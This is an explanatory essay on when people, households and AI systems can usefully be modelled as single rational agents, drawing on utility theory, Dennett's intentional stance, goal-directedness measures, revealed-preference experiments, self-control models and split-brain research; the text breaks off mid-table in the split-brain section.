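# Modelling people, organisations and AI systems as single rational agents

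## What it means to model a system as one rational agent

A unitary model describes a system as one agent, with one set of beliefs and one set of goals. People use such models all the time, mostly without noticing, as when a newspaper reports that a company wants market share or a diplomat explains what a foreign government fears. But companies and governments have many parts, whose aims may conflict. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists accept the simplification because one goal and a few beliefs are much easier to analyse than the goals and beliefs of ten thousand employees. The resulting error in a forecast may be small, or large enough to make the forecast useless.

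Here, a rational agent is a system whose choices are consistent with pursuing stable goals, given its beliefs. It need not be wise, selfish or conscious. A subagent is a part of a system that can itself be described as having beliefs and goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a small artificial example, a learning program made of an "actor" and a "critic". The actor picks actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the program as a whole behaves as if it did. We can describe the program as two subagents or as one agent, and we need a criterion to choose between these descriptions.

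### Beliefs, preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard theory with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The walker's beliefs are degrees of confidence, written as probabilities: 0.6 for rain, 0.4 for no rain. The walker's preferences are rankings. Staying dry with free hands beats staying dry with an umbrella, which beats getting wet. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, here 10, 5 and 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

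$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If 10, 5 and 0 are replaced with 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it at home. The gaps between the numbers therefore matter as well as their order.

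An agent's utilities cannot be observed directly, but in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover them from its preferences alone. The agent must rank lotteries (gambles with known odds) as well as sure outcomes, and its preferences must meet four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs unranked, which is different from finding them equally good. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, for any C. Continuity, a more technical condition, requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C finds some gamble between A and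 C exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with higher expected utility. Their proof constructs this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that the agent would accept as a fair swap for it. For example, if the best outcome is a week by the sea and the worst is a week at the office, a week in the mountains has utility 0.7 if the agent values it exactly as much as a 70 per cent chance of the sea and a 30 per cent chance of the office. The preferences determine the whole function except its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Alice's and Bob's utilities therefore have no common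 unit, so adding them up for a group requires an extra assumption.

The theorem establishes that a suitable function exists, but not whether the agent calculates with it or has ever thought about it. It also assumes a complete ranking of every possible lottery, while an observer of a real company has only a few hundred past decisions to work from. Philosophers often defend the theorem's conditions as requirements of rationality, because agents who violate them are open to money pumps, which are series of individually acceptable trades that leave them worse off by their own standards. That argument concerns how agents ought to choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, economists also use the theory to predict how people do choose, and in many real situations it predicts badly.

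### Dennett's stance and the case for looking inside

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained belief in terms of prediction. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it is designed to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably in this way across many situations has beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it does. He wrote in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that such a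 system counts as an intentional system "whatever its innards".

Dennett's best illustration is a telephone call. Mrs Gardner learns that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper who hears only her side of this short conversation can predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics could predict the same thing, but only by tracking every particle on the route, including when the car brakes five miles away to avoid a collision. Dennett claimed less precision for the stance than this example might suggest. In chess, it seldom picks out the exact move, but it cuts a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

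Many philosophers think an agent must also have the right inner organisation. Ned Block argued this about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), but the point also applies to agency. Two systems could behave identically, in actual and in other possible circumstances, yet one could be intelligent and the other not because they process information differently. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises this "blockhead" argument as the worry that a machine might merely have memorised its answers. Block allowed that intelligent systems could work differently from humans. He imagined Martians who trade with people and write for human journals but think by quite different mechanisms, and he counted them as intelligent. Other writers look to life instead of thought. The note *Ground of Agency/Mindness* contrasts the usual package of beliefs,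 utility function and decision rule with a view on which an agent is something that maintains its own constitution while it adapts to change.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block by attributing his machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour and denying that its inner processes settle the matter. Dennett replied instead that a demanding enough behavioural standard already constrains a system's internal structure. A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and if someone wires it to a water tank they become beliefs about water. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, it would soon fit no job except heating rooms. It would also need a great deal of internal structure, because each small increase in what a system can handle tends to multiply the complexity of the design required. A memorised table covering every possible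 conversation would be too large for any physical machine.

For forecasting, the two camps differ less than they seem to. If a memoriser and a reasoner would act alike in all circumstances, the same model predicts both. But no observer sees all circumstances, so knowing the mechanism is useful evidence about how a system will act in situations that have not yet come up.

### Why a good fit to the past proves little

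Dennett proposed a theory about the lectern in the hall where he was speaking: it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The theory correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett rejected it because everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and he had chosen the beliefs and desires to match.

The same trick works with utility functions. A function that assigns 1 to whatever a system did at each moment and 0 to everything else makes the system a perfect utility maximiser, but it doesn't help an observer predict what the system will do next. A simpler version assigns every outcome the same number. Every choice is then tied for best, so the function fits a person, a stock exchange and a falling stone equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that modelling something in this way yields no false predictions because it yields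 no substantive ones. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace the point to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. They add the case of a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees, which can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

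The utility axioms do not remove the difficulty by themselves, because they have empirical content only once someone has fixed what counts as the same outcome. For example, a person who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea seems to violate transitivity. But an observer can always remove the violation by counting tea when coffee is on offer and tea when juice is on offer as separate outcomes.

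Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs also makes its goals harder to infer from its behaviour. A dog that walks past a bowl of food may not be hungry, or may not know that the food is there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this ambiguity is usually manageable with animals, because an observer can reasonably guess that the goal is feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and then work back from behaviour to belief. With language models, the programs behind chatbots, the goals are often as uncertain as the beliefs, and many combinations of the two will explain the same act.

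### A test on new choices

Modelling a lectern as a rational agent yields no prediction that could have failed. The test for a unitary model is therefore whether it predicts new choices, and responses to changed conditions, better than a rival model of similar complexity.

Suppose a clerk buys lunch from the same stall every day, either soup at €4 or a sandwich at €5. Two observers, Ines and Otto, study ten lunches. The clerk bought soup on five of the six cold days and a sandwich on all four warm days. Ines models the clerk as an agent who buys whichever lunch gives more value for its price, and who values soup at €1 more than a sandwich on cold days and €3 less on warm days. Otto writes down a table of habits, with soup for cold days and a sandwich for warm days. Each model has two entries and gets nine of the ten lunches right, so the record gives no reason to prefer Ines's model to Otto's.

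Then the price of soup rises to €7, which is €2 more than a sandwich. Soup is worth only €1 more than a sandwich on a cold day, so Ines now forecasts sandwiches in all weather. Otto's table doesn't include prices, so his forecast doesn't change. Of the next ten days, five are cold and five are warm. The clerk might respond to the price and buy soup on only one of the cold days, or might carry on as before.

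| | Ines (utility rule) | Otto (habit table) |
|---|---|---|
| First ten lunches | 9 right | 9 right |
| Next ten, if the clerk mostly switches | 9 right | 6 right |
| Next ten, if the clerk carries on | 5 right | 10 right |

Ines had to write down her €1 before the price changed because the first ten lunches did not determine it. Soup was €1 cheaper then, so any cold-day figure above minus €1 would have fitted them equally well. If the clerk keeps buying soup on cold days after the price rise and Ines then raises her figure to €3, she fits all the cold-day lunches again, but she has only done what Dennett did for the lectern. Her account regains some credibility if she keeps the new figure, because it predicts that the clerk will give up soup once the price passes €8, which a further rise could disprove. Otto can also add a line for expensive soup to his table, but he will need another line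 for every new price, whereas Ines's two numbers cover them all. The test should include complexity because a long enough list of habits can imitate any agent, and a complicated enough utility function can imitate any list of habits.

In principle, an experimenter who could keep changing prices would learn exactly what the clerk wants. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this is guaranteed only if the experimenter sees everything relevant and can freely design the situations, and the subject chooses optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to new settings. Real subjects don't meet the last two conditions, and a historian studying a government cannot rerun the missile crisis under different conditions. In practice, the test only compares models, so if the rational-agent model beats a weak rival, such as a poor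 table of habits, that is little evidence in its favour.

### Two formal versions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's distinction into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the goal it pursues. Any system can be described either way. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is essentially a huge list of numbers, but it can be described in a few words as trying to win at Go.

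They start with even odds between device and agent and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many particular models. In the most general version, each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its weight, which is one way to penalise complexity. The probability of a whole path under a hypothesis is the product of step-by-step forecasts, each based only on earlier steps, so the score measures prediction rather than fit in hindsight.

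The experiment used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered about 10¹⁴ tables, each giving a move for every combination of last move and object ahead. The agent hypothesis covered four models, one per balloon, and allowed for mistakes. Each hypothesis received a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the path, so lower was better. For a path that circled for 25 steps, the penalty was 18.0 under the device hypothesis and 37.5 under the agent hypothesis. For a straight run to the magenta balloon, the penalties were 18.2 and 11.3, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent's, because fixed reactions are unlikely to lead to such a distant target. Following the walls was classified as a device's behaviour, even though it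 is tempting to describe it as wanting to avoid walls.

One path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model with a single fixed goal gave this path a penalty of 92.1, far worse than the 64.5 under the device model. When Orseau and colleagues let the goal change along the way, with a small reduction in probability for each change, the penalty for the same path fell to 30.3. A system that scores poorly under a model with one stable goal may have no goals or several in succession, and only a comparison with richer models can distinguish these cases.

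MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how strongly a system pursues a given goal. They choose a decision to explain and a utility function that might explain it. For each level of success that an agent could reach, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the forecast assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. Then they find the level that best predicts the actual behaviour and subtract the score of blind guessing:

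$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π is the actual behaviour, π′ ranges over the forecasts built from the utility function U, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based forecast scores −0.50 and a coin-toss forecast scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

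In a second grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target region from one square along each edge to four. The score for the official goal fell, even though the behaviour was optimal every time, because satisfying an easier goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. Similarly, "the firm wants to survive" is a weak hypothesis because nearly everything a firm does is compatible with it.

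They acknowledge that their score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. If the goal may refer to the system's own actions, every perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as the hindsight trick. They avoid this by leaving the actions out, and mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as another remedy. They also measure fit under only one set of conditions, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them. A further weakness is that they compare the goal-based model only with chance. Otto's clerk, who buys soup out of habit when it is cold, would score far better than chance. Orseau and colleagues use a better comparison, but all their paths run through a grid whose balloons stay put. Neither set of experiments includes anything like the change in prices that settled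 the question at the lunch stall. Jørgensen and colleagues include a minimal form of it in their definition, which requires a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two contexts.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, suggest that without the cheese, a wandering mouse is indistinguishable from one pursuing it. MacDermott's team had proved that the score in such a case is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the maximum, so every behaviour is equally directed at the absent cheese. This seems to misread the score. Zero means that the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing cheese predicts its behaviour no better than chance, which is the right result in a maze without cheese. Their worry about granularity is more serious. The mouse's behaviour in one maze can't show whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an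 end to its hunger. Swapping the cheese for bread would help, but each such swap settles one ambiguity and leaves others. They also consider adding a second mouse. Each animal's best move then depends on what the other will do, so the single-agent calculation no longer applies, and the methods that replace it need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

### Agency and the choice of frame

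Abel and colleagues conclude more generally from such difficulties that an observer can say whether a system is an agent only after choosing a frame of reference. They adopt an existing list of four conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a prior commitment.

An agent needs a boundary, but a person feeling their way with a stick has at least two possible boundaries, one that includes the stick and one that stops at the hand. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird beating its wings seems to meet this condition and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not, but in a formal causal model the answer can change with the choice of variables. An agent must have a goal, and because any system can be described as having some goal, the observer needs a principle for ruling out trivial ones. Finally, an agent must adapt to what happens to it. Whether a fixed rule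 that maps each input to an output counts as adaptive depends on whether a change in output is enough or the rule itself must change.

Abel and colleagues' argument is informal, and they leave a precise definition of frames and a proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong if some frames predict better than others. They themselves mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing among frames. Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure and hold that it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

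A model used for prediction only needs to fit the system's behaviour. Dennett held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Observers are likewise free to choose a frame, but how well it predicts is objective. Because the answer depends on the frame, asking whether a firm or a family is an agent requires stating where it begins and ends, which of its choices are to be explained, and what the rival model is. An observer who models a married couple as one agent will forecast next month's spending differently from one who models each spouse as an agent, and both forecasts can be checked against what the couple spends.

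## A person: shopping choices, self-control and split brains

Economists developed utility functions to describe individual people, especially their spending. Shopping is also a convenient test of the unitary model because prices keep changing. A single price rise distinguished Ines's model from Otto's at the lunch stall, and two years of supermarket receipts contain many price changes.

### Shopping choices

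Suppose a shopper spends €10 a week on fruit. In the first week peaches cost €2 a kilo and plums €1, and the shopper buys mostly peaches. In the second week the prices have swapped, and the shopper buys mostly plums.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg peaches, 2 kg plums | €10 (bought) | €8 |
| 2 kg peaches, 4 kg plums | €8 | €10 (bought) |

In week 1 the shopper bought the first basket, but could have bought the second and spent the remaining €2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, the first basket must have the higher utility. In week 2 the same reasoning gives the second basket the higher utility, but no single utility function can rank each basket above the other.

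The shopper has broken a rule called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a shopper buys one basket when another costs the same or less, the purchase directly reveals a preference for the first. GARP requires that if a chain of such preferences leads from basket A to basket Z, the shopper never buys Z when A is cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases obeys GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that rises with every good fits the whole list.

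Most people break GARP somewhere, so researchers measure how badly, usually with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they shrink every budget by the same fraction until no contradiction remains. The fruit buyer's budgets have to fall from €10 to €8, so the index is 0.80. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* that a score of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each purchase above every basket that was more than 5 per cent cheaper.

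A shopper can also score 1 without having faced a real test. Suppose the fruit buyer had bought 2 kilos of peaches and 6 of plums in week 1, then 6 of peaches and 2 of plums in week 2. Each basket would have cost €14 at the other week's prices, so neither purchase would show which basket the shopper prefers. Researchers therefore compare shoppers' scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random.

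In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave the test to 1,182 adults from a panel representing Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant saw 25 lines, one at a time, and picked a point on each to decide how many units went into each of two accounts. The slope of the line set the price of a unit in one account in terms of units in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts, each with equal probability, at €0.25 a unit. The participants therefore knew the odds and the prices, and the experimenters knew all the options each person had.

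The scores averaged 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by an average of about 12 per cent to remove a participant's contradictions. The median was 0.930, but a tenth of participants scored below about 0.68, according to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the experimenters. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though its 50 lines made it a harder test. Among the Dutch participants, those with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those with low incomes, and the young scored 5.1 points higher than the old.

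Poor choices can still get a high score. Someone who always puts everything into the left-hand account scores 1, because the choices maximise "money in the left-hand account". But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so on the many lines where the left-hand one is more expensive, this person could get a larger payout at the same odds by choosing the right-hand one. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

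They then compared each household's wealth with the score of whoever mainly handled its finances. In the main sample of 517 households, a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the calculation gave 15 to 19 per cent. Also controlling for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan hardly changed the result. Choi and colleagues infer that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that people also use outside it. This is plausible because wealth accumulates through many decisions, but the correlation could also arise because financial worries make people choose less carefully in an experiment.

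If people had such a general ability, those who choose consistently in one setting should also do so in another. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China with 22 choices the same people made between two accounts, much like the Dutch ones. The average consistency scores were almost identical, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. But the correlation between a person's two scores was close to zero, and three other indices of consistency gave the same result. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores correlated moderately between choices about risk and choices about sharing money with a stranger (0.41), and more weakly when one of the tasks was about food (0.25 and 0.31). Within the supermarket, a customer's scores in different pairs of years correlated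 only weakly (0.11 to 0.19).

The supermarket average is also less impressive than it looks, because completely random spending, which rarely scored above 0.9, is a weak benchmark. Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter test, shuffling each customer's own spending shares among the 24 monthly budgets 10,000 times. This keeps the customer's general taste for meat but removes any response to prices. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people were significantly more consistent than their shuffled data, compared with only 23 per cent in the supermarket. For most supermarket customers, then, a utility function predicted little beyond roughly how much they spend on meat.

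The customers may still be coherent, because the calculation treats all meat as one good and assumes that tastes stay fixed for two years, while real tastes vary with the season and with who is coming to dinner. Even a perfect score does not show how a person chooses. Someone who always spends half the fruit budget on peaches and half on plums obeys GARP at any prices, because this habit maximises the product of the two quantities. That utility function and the habit describe the same behaviour, so changing the prices could not distinguish them.

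Ross argues in *The Economic Agent* that economists need not worry about this. When the economist Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference theory in the 1930s and 1940s, his utility functions described actual and hypothetical behaviour, not inner feelings. On Ross's reading, an economic agent is whatever a utility function is ascribed to, and nothing in the theory requires exactly one agent per human body. Whether one agent per body is a good model is then an empirical question, and people who regret their own choices are an obvious place to look for cases where it fails.

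### Preferences that reverse with time

Choi and colleagues point out that choices can violate GARP when some factor outside the basket, such as the time of choosing, changes what a person wants. Psychologists have studied this most closely with rewards that arrive at different dates. In a common formula, which James Mazur fitted to the choices of pigeons in the 1980s, the present value of a reward falls with delay as follows:

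$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, which is why this is called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose k is 0.2 per day and a person can choose between €60 on a certain date and €100 five days later.

| When the person compares them | Value of €60 | Value of €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the earlier date | 20 | 25 |
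| On the earlier date | 60 | 50 |

Ten days ahead, the person plans to wait for the €100, but on the day they take the €60. Their preference switches two and a half days before the smaller payment, even though the payments haven't changed. Exponential discounting, in which each day of delay removes the same percentage of value, never produces such a switch, because the ratio between the two values is the same every day.

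An experimenter who asks people about near and distant rewards in only one session cannot be sure that their preferences would reverse in this way. In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou showed that an agent with stable goals can discount hyperbolically if it doesn't know how likely promised rewards are to disappear. With suitable initial beliefs, its values would exactly match the first row of the table. But if both payments are still on offer after ten days, it has learned that the risk is lower than it had thought. It now values the €100 at €75, and waits. To tell changing goals from changing beliefs, the experimenter has to follow the same person until the smaller reward is available.

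### Two selves, or one self with temptations

Economists have modelled genuine reversals of preference either by dividing the person into several agents or by keeping one agent with more complicated preferences. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the person in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), comparing a person to a firm with an owner and a manager. In their model, a "planner" cares about the whole of life, while a series of "doers" each exist for one period and care only about that period. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending, which makes it less enjoyable, or can adopt rules that take the decision away from the doer. The model explains why people once joined Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid little interest and locked the money up until December.

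Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed the idea in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006). A patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves play a game in which the long-run self can change what the short-run selves want, at a cost that depends on how much immediate pleasure the person gives up. Fudenberg and Levine used this game to derive a single-agent model with the same outcome, in which the agent maximises long-run utility minus the cost of self-control.

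Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had already started from a single agent in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Their agent has preferences over menus as well as over meals. In standard theory a longer menu is never worse, since one can ignore the additions. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent may prefer a menu without cake. The value of a menu M is

$$W(M)=\max_{x\in M}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in M}v(y)$$

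where u is what the agent would want with no temptation about and v is the strength of temptation. Let salad have u = 10 and v = 0, and cake u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10. With both dishes available the agent still picks salad, since 10 beats 4 + 5, but resisting the cake costs 5, so the menu is worth only 5. If the cake's pull rises to 8, the agent eats the cake and the menu is worth 4. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Levine's model, where the cost is proportional to the pleasure forgone, the two-self model yields this very formula. Choosing between the two descriptions is then a matter of convenience.

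The models differ when the cost of self-control rises more than proportionally, or when something else uses up the capacity for it. Fudenberg and Levine cite an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999), who asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those memorising seven digits, 63 per cent chose cake, against 41 per cent of those memorising two. The result fits both a long-run self with limited resources and a single agent whose v rises when it is distracted, so describing a person as two selves helps only if it leads to further predictions about what distracts whom.

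The psychiatrist George Ainslie kept the hyperbolic curve but did not use a planner. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he treats a person as a succession of selves who bargain with each other. Today's self would like to take the €60 and have all later selves wait for the €100. But if today's self gives in, later selves will see that it did and have less reason to hold out. For the same reason, deciding whether to smoke one cigarette means deciding about a whole series of them.

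Suppose the pair of rewards above comes up four times, ten days apart, and today's self expects all four choices to go the same way. Taking the smaller reward each time is worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6 today. Waiting each time is worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2. A person who would take the €60 in a single choice therefore waits when the choices are bundled. Bundling makes no difference to an exponential discounter, so the ordinary single-agent model does not predict this change. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) found that students were more willing to wait for money or pizza when they linked a choice to a series of similar ones.

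Hyperbolic selves and Gul and Pesendorfer's agent also behave differently when they expect to resist temptation. A self that expects its successors to resist the cake has no reason to pay to have it removed, but an agent who finds resistance tiring does. Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested this by giving people a tedious task and the chance to read a tempting story during it. Between a quarter and a third preferred to have no access to the story even though they expected to resist it. Some of them were given access anyway, by chance, and nearly all of those resisted. For these people, a model of a single agent who finds self-control tiring predicts better than a model of a series of selves in conflict.

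Commitment devices are arrangements that restrict one's own later choices. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin designed one with a bank in the Philippines. It was a savings account that paid no extra interest and did not let customers withdraw their money until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen themselves. After surveying 1,777 current and former customers, the team offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28 per cent) opened one. A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were significantly more likely to sign up.

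An agent with stable preferences would not need such an account to guard against its own later choices, but it might want one to guard against other people. A locked account also protects money from a spouse or a cousin who asks for a loan, and the bank's records cannot show which reason a customer had. This explanation is less likely for an account that Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered to Filipino smokers, whose balance went to charity unless they passed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. Most people offered an account in both trials declined it, perhaps because they expected, rightly or wrongly, that they would not give in to temptation.

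In all these experiments, we can infer a planner or a doer only from the choices they are supposed to explain. We can always say that the doer won if someone eats the cake and that the planner won if they don't. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, except that here we choose two sets of desires to fit the behaviour instead of one. The models become informative when they specify in advance what will change the outcome, as Ainslie's does with bundles.

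Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, divided the mind much further in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky's "agents" are processes so simple that none of them has a mind. When a child plays with blocks, an agent called Builder calls on others that find a block, grasp it and put it on the tower, while Wrecker waits to knock the tower down. Minsky proposed that an agent loses influence over its rivals the longer its own subordinates stay in conflict, so a child whose Builder and Wrecker cannot settle their dispute soon stops playing and goes to eat. Most of these parts are too simple to count as subagents, since finding a block requires hardly any beliefs or goals. They belong to an account of mechanism, which may well be right without improving on the forecast that a hungry child will stop playing. (A further way to divide a person, as a committee whose members each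 hold a veto, leads to gaps in preferences instead of reversals.)

### Split brains

The self-control models divide a person into selves that have different goals but know the same things. Brain surgery can also divide what a person knows. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, which surgeons have sometimes cut to relieve severe epilepsy. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can speak.

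In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga used this layout to send information to one half of the brain at a time. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives an example from Michael Miller, a former student of Gazzaniga's. A patient with closed eyes can name a comb held in the right hand. The patient can't name it when it is in the left hand, but runs it through their hair when told to use it. Another patient, known as Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and could not explain why.

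An observer who models such a patient as one agent with one set of beliefs has to say that the patient both knows and does not know about the comb. A model with two subagents does better, because it predicts which hand can use the comb and whether the patient can name it, based on the side where the comb is presented. The experimenter can also change one subagent's information without changing the other's, which nobody has managed with a planner and a doer.

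Sometimes the two halves of the brain seem to have combined what they know when one hand has only drawn two separate words. When a patient known as JW saw the word "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, rather than a sausage in a bun, as Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) recall in *Unifying control over the body*. The hand could draw both words probably because each half of the brain has some control over the hand on its own side.

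However, there was also evidence for unity from the start. Patients behave normally in company and report feeling unchanged after the operation. In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues tested two patients with complete cuts and confirmed that they could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides. But the patients could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field, equally well with either hand or in words. They also identified many objects at well above chance. How they responded made no difference, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery splits perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

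Volz and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga, replied that the two halves may have learned to pass each other hints. A slight movement of the eyes or face could signal to one half where the other had seen a flash. An earlier patient, LB, could name any number from 2 to 9 shown to his right hemisphere, but he took steadily longer as the numbers got larger. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Deeper parts of the brain, which the surgery spares, could also carry rough information about location between the halves. Pinto and colleagues had argued that there was little time for hints, because their patient pointed to a flash just as fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues thought that years of practice might make hints that fast. They also noted that Pinto's team had not reported response times for the spoken answers, where a delay would have been most revealing.

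They also pointed to tasks in which split-brain patients outperform people with intact brains. Patients searched for a target among other items about twice as fast when half the items were on each side as when all were on one side, while people with intact brains were no faster when the items were divided. Two searchers working in parallel would produce this result. The result does not show two agents in any fuller sense, since an intact brain also runs many processes in parallel.

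In 2020 de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who came from both sides of the dispute, agreed in their joint review *Split-Brain* that cutting the corpus callosum breaks up perception much more than control of action. They also agreed that the evidence could not settle whether a patient contains one conscious agent or two. One of their examples was Joe, who played a guessing game with himself. When a digit appeared on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. This looks like two agents in conversation, but it could be one agent who knows the answer and has trouble finding the word.

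The better model for predicting a split-brain patient's behaviour depends on the task. The two-agent model predicts correctly when a comb is placed in the patient's left hand. But if a light flashes on the left, an observer can treat the patient as one agent and expect a correct response with either hand or in speech.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a patient, BT, who showed no sign of the division. Surgeons had meant to cut his whole corpus callosum, but a congested artery made it too dangerous to finish, and they left about a centimetre at the back. The researchers compared BT with three people whose cuts were complete. They expected the two halves of his brain to share visual information and little else, because the remaining fibres normally serve vision.

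In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on either that hand or the other.

| Patient | Cut | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
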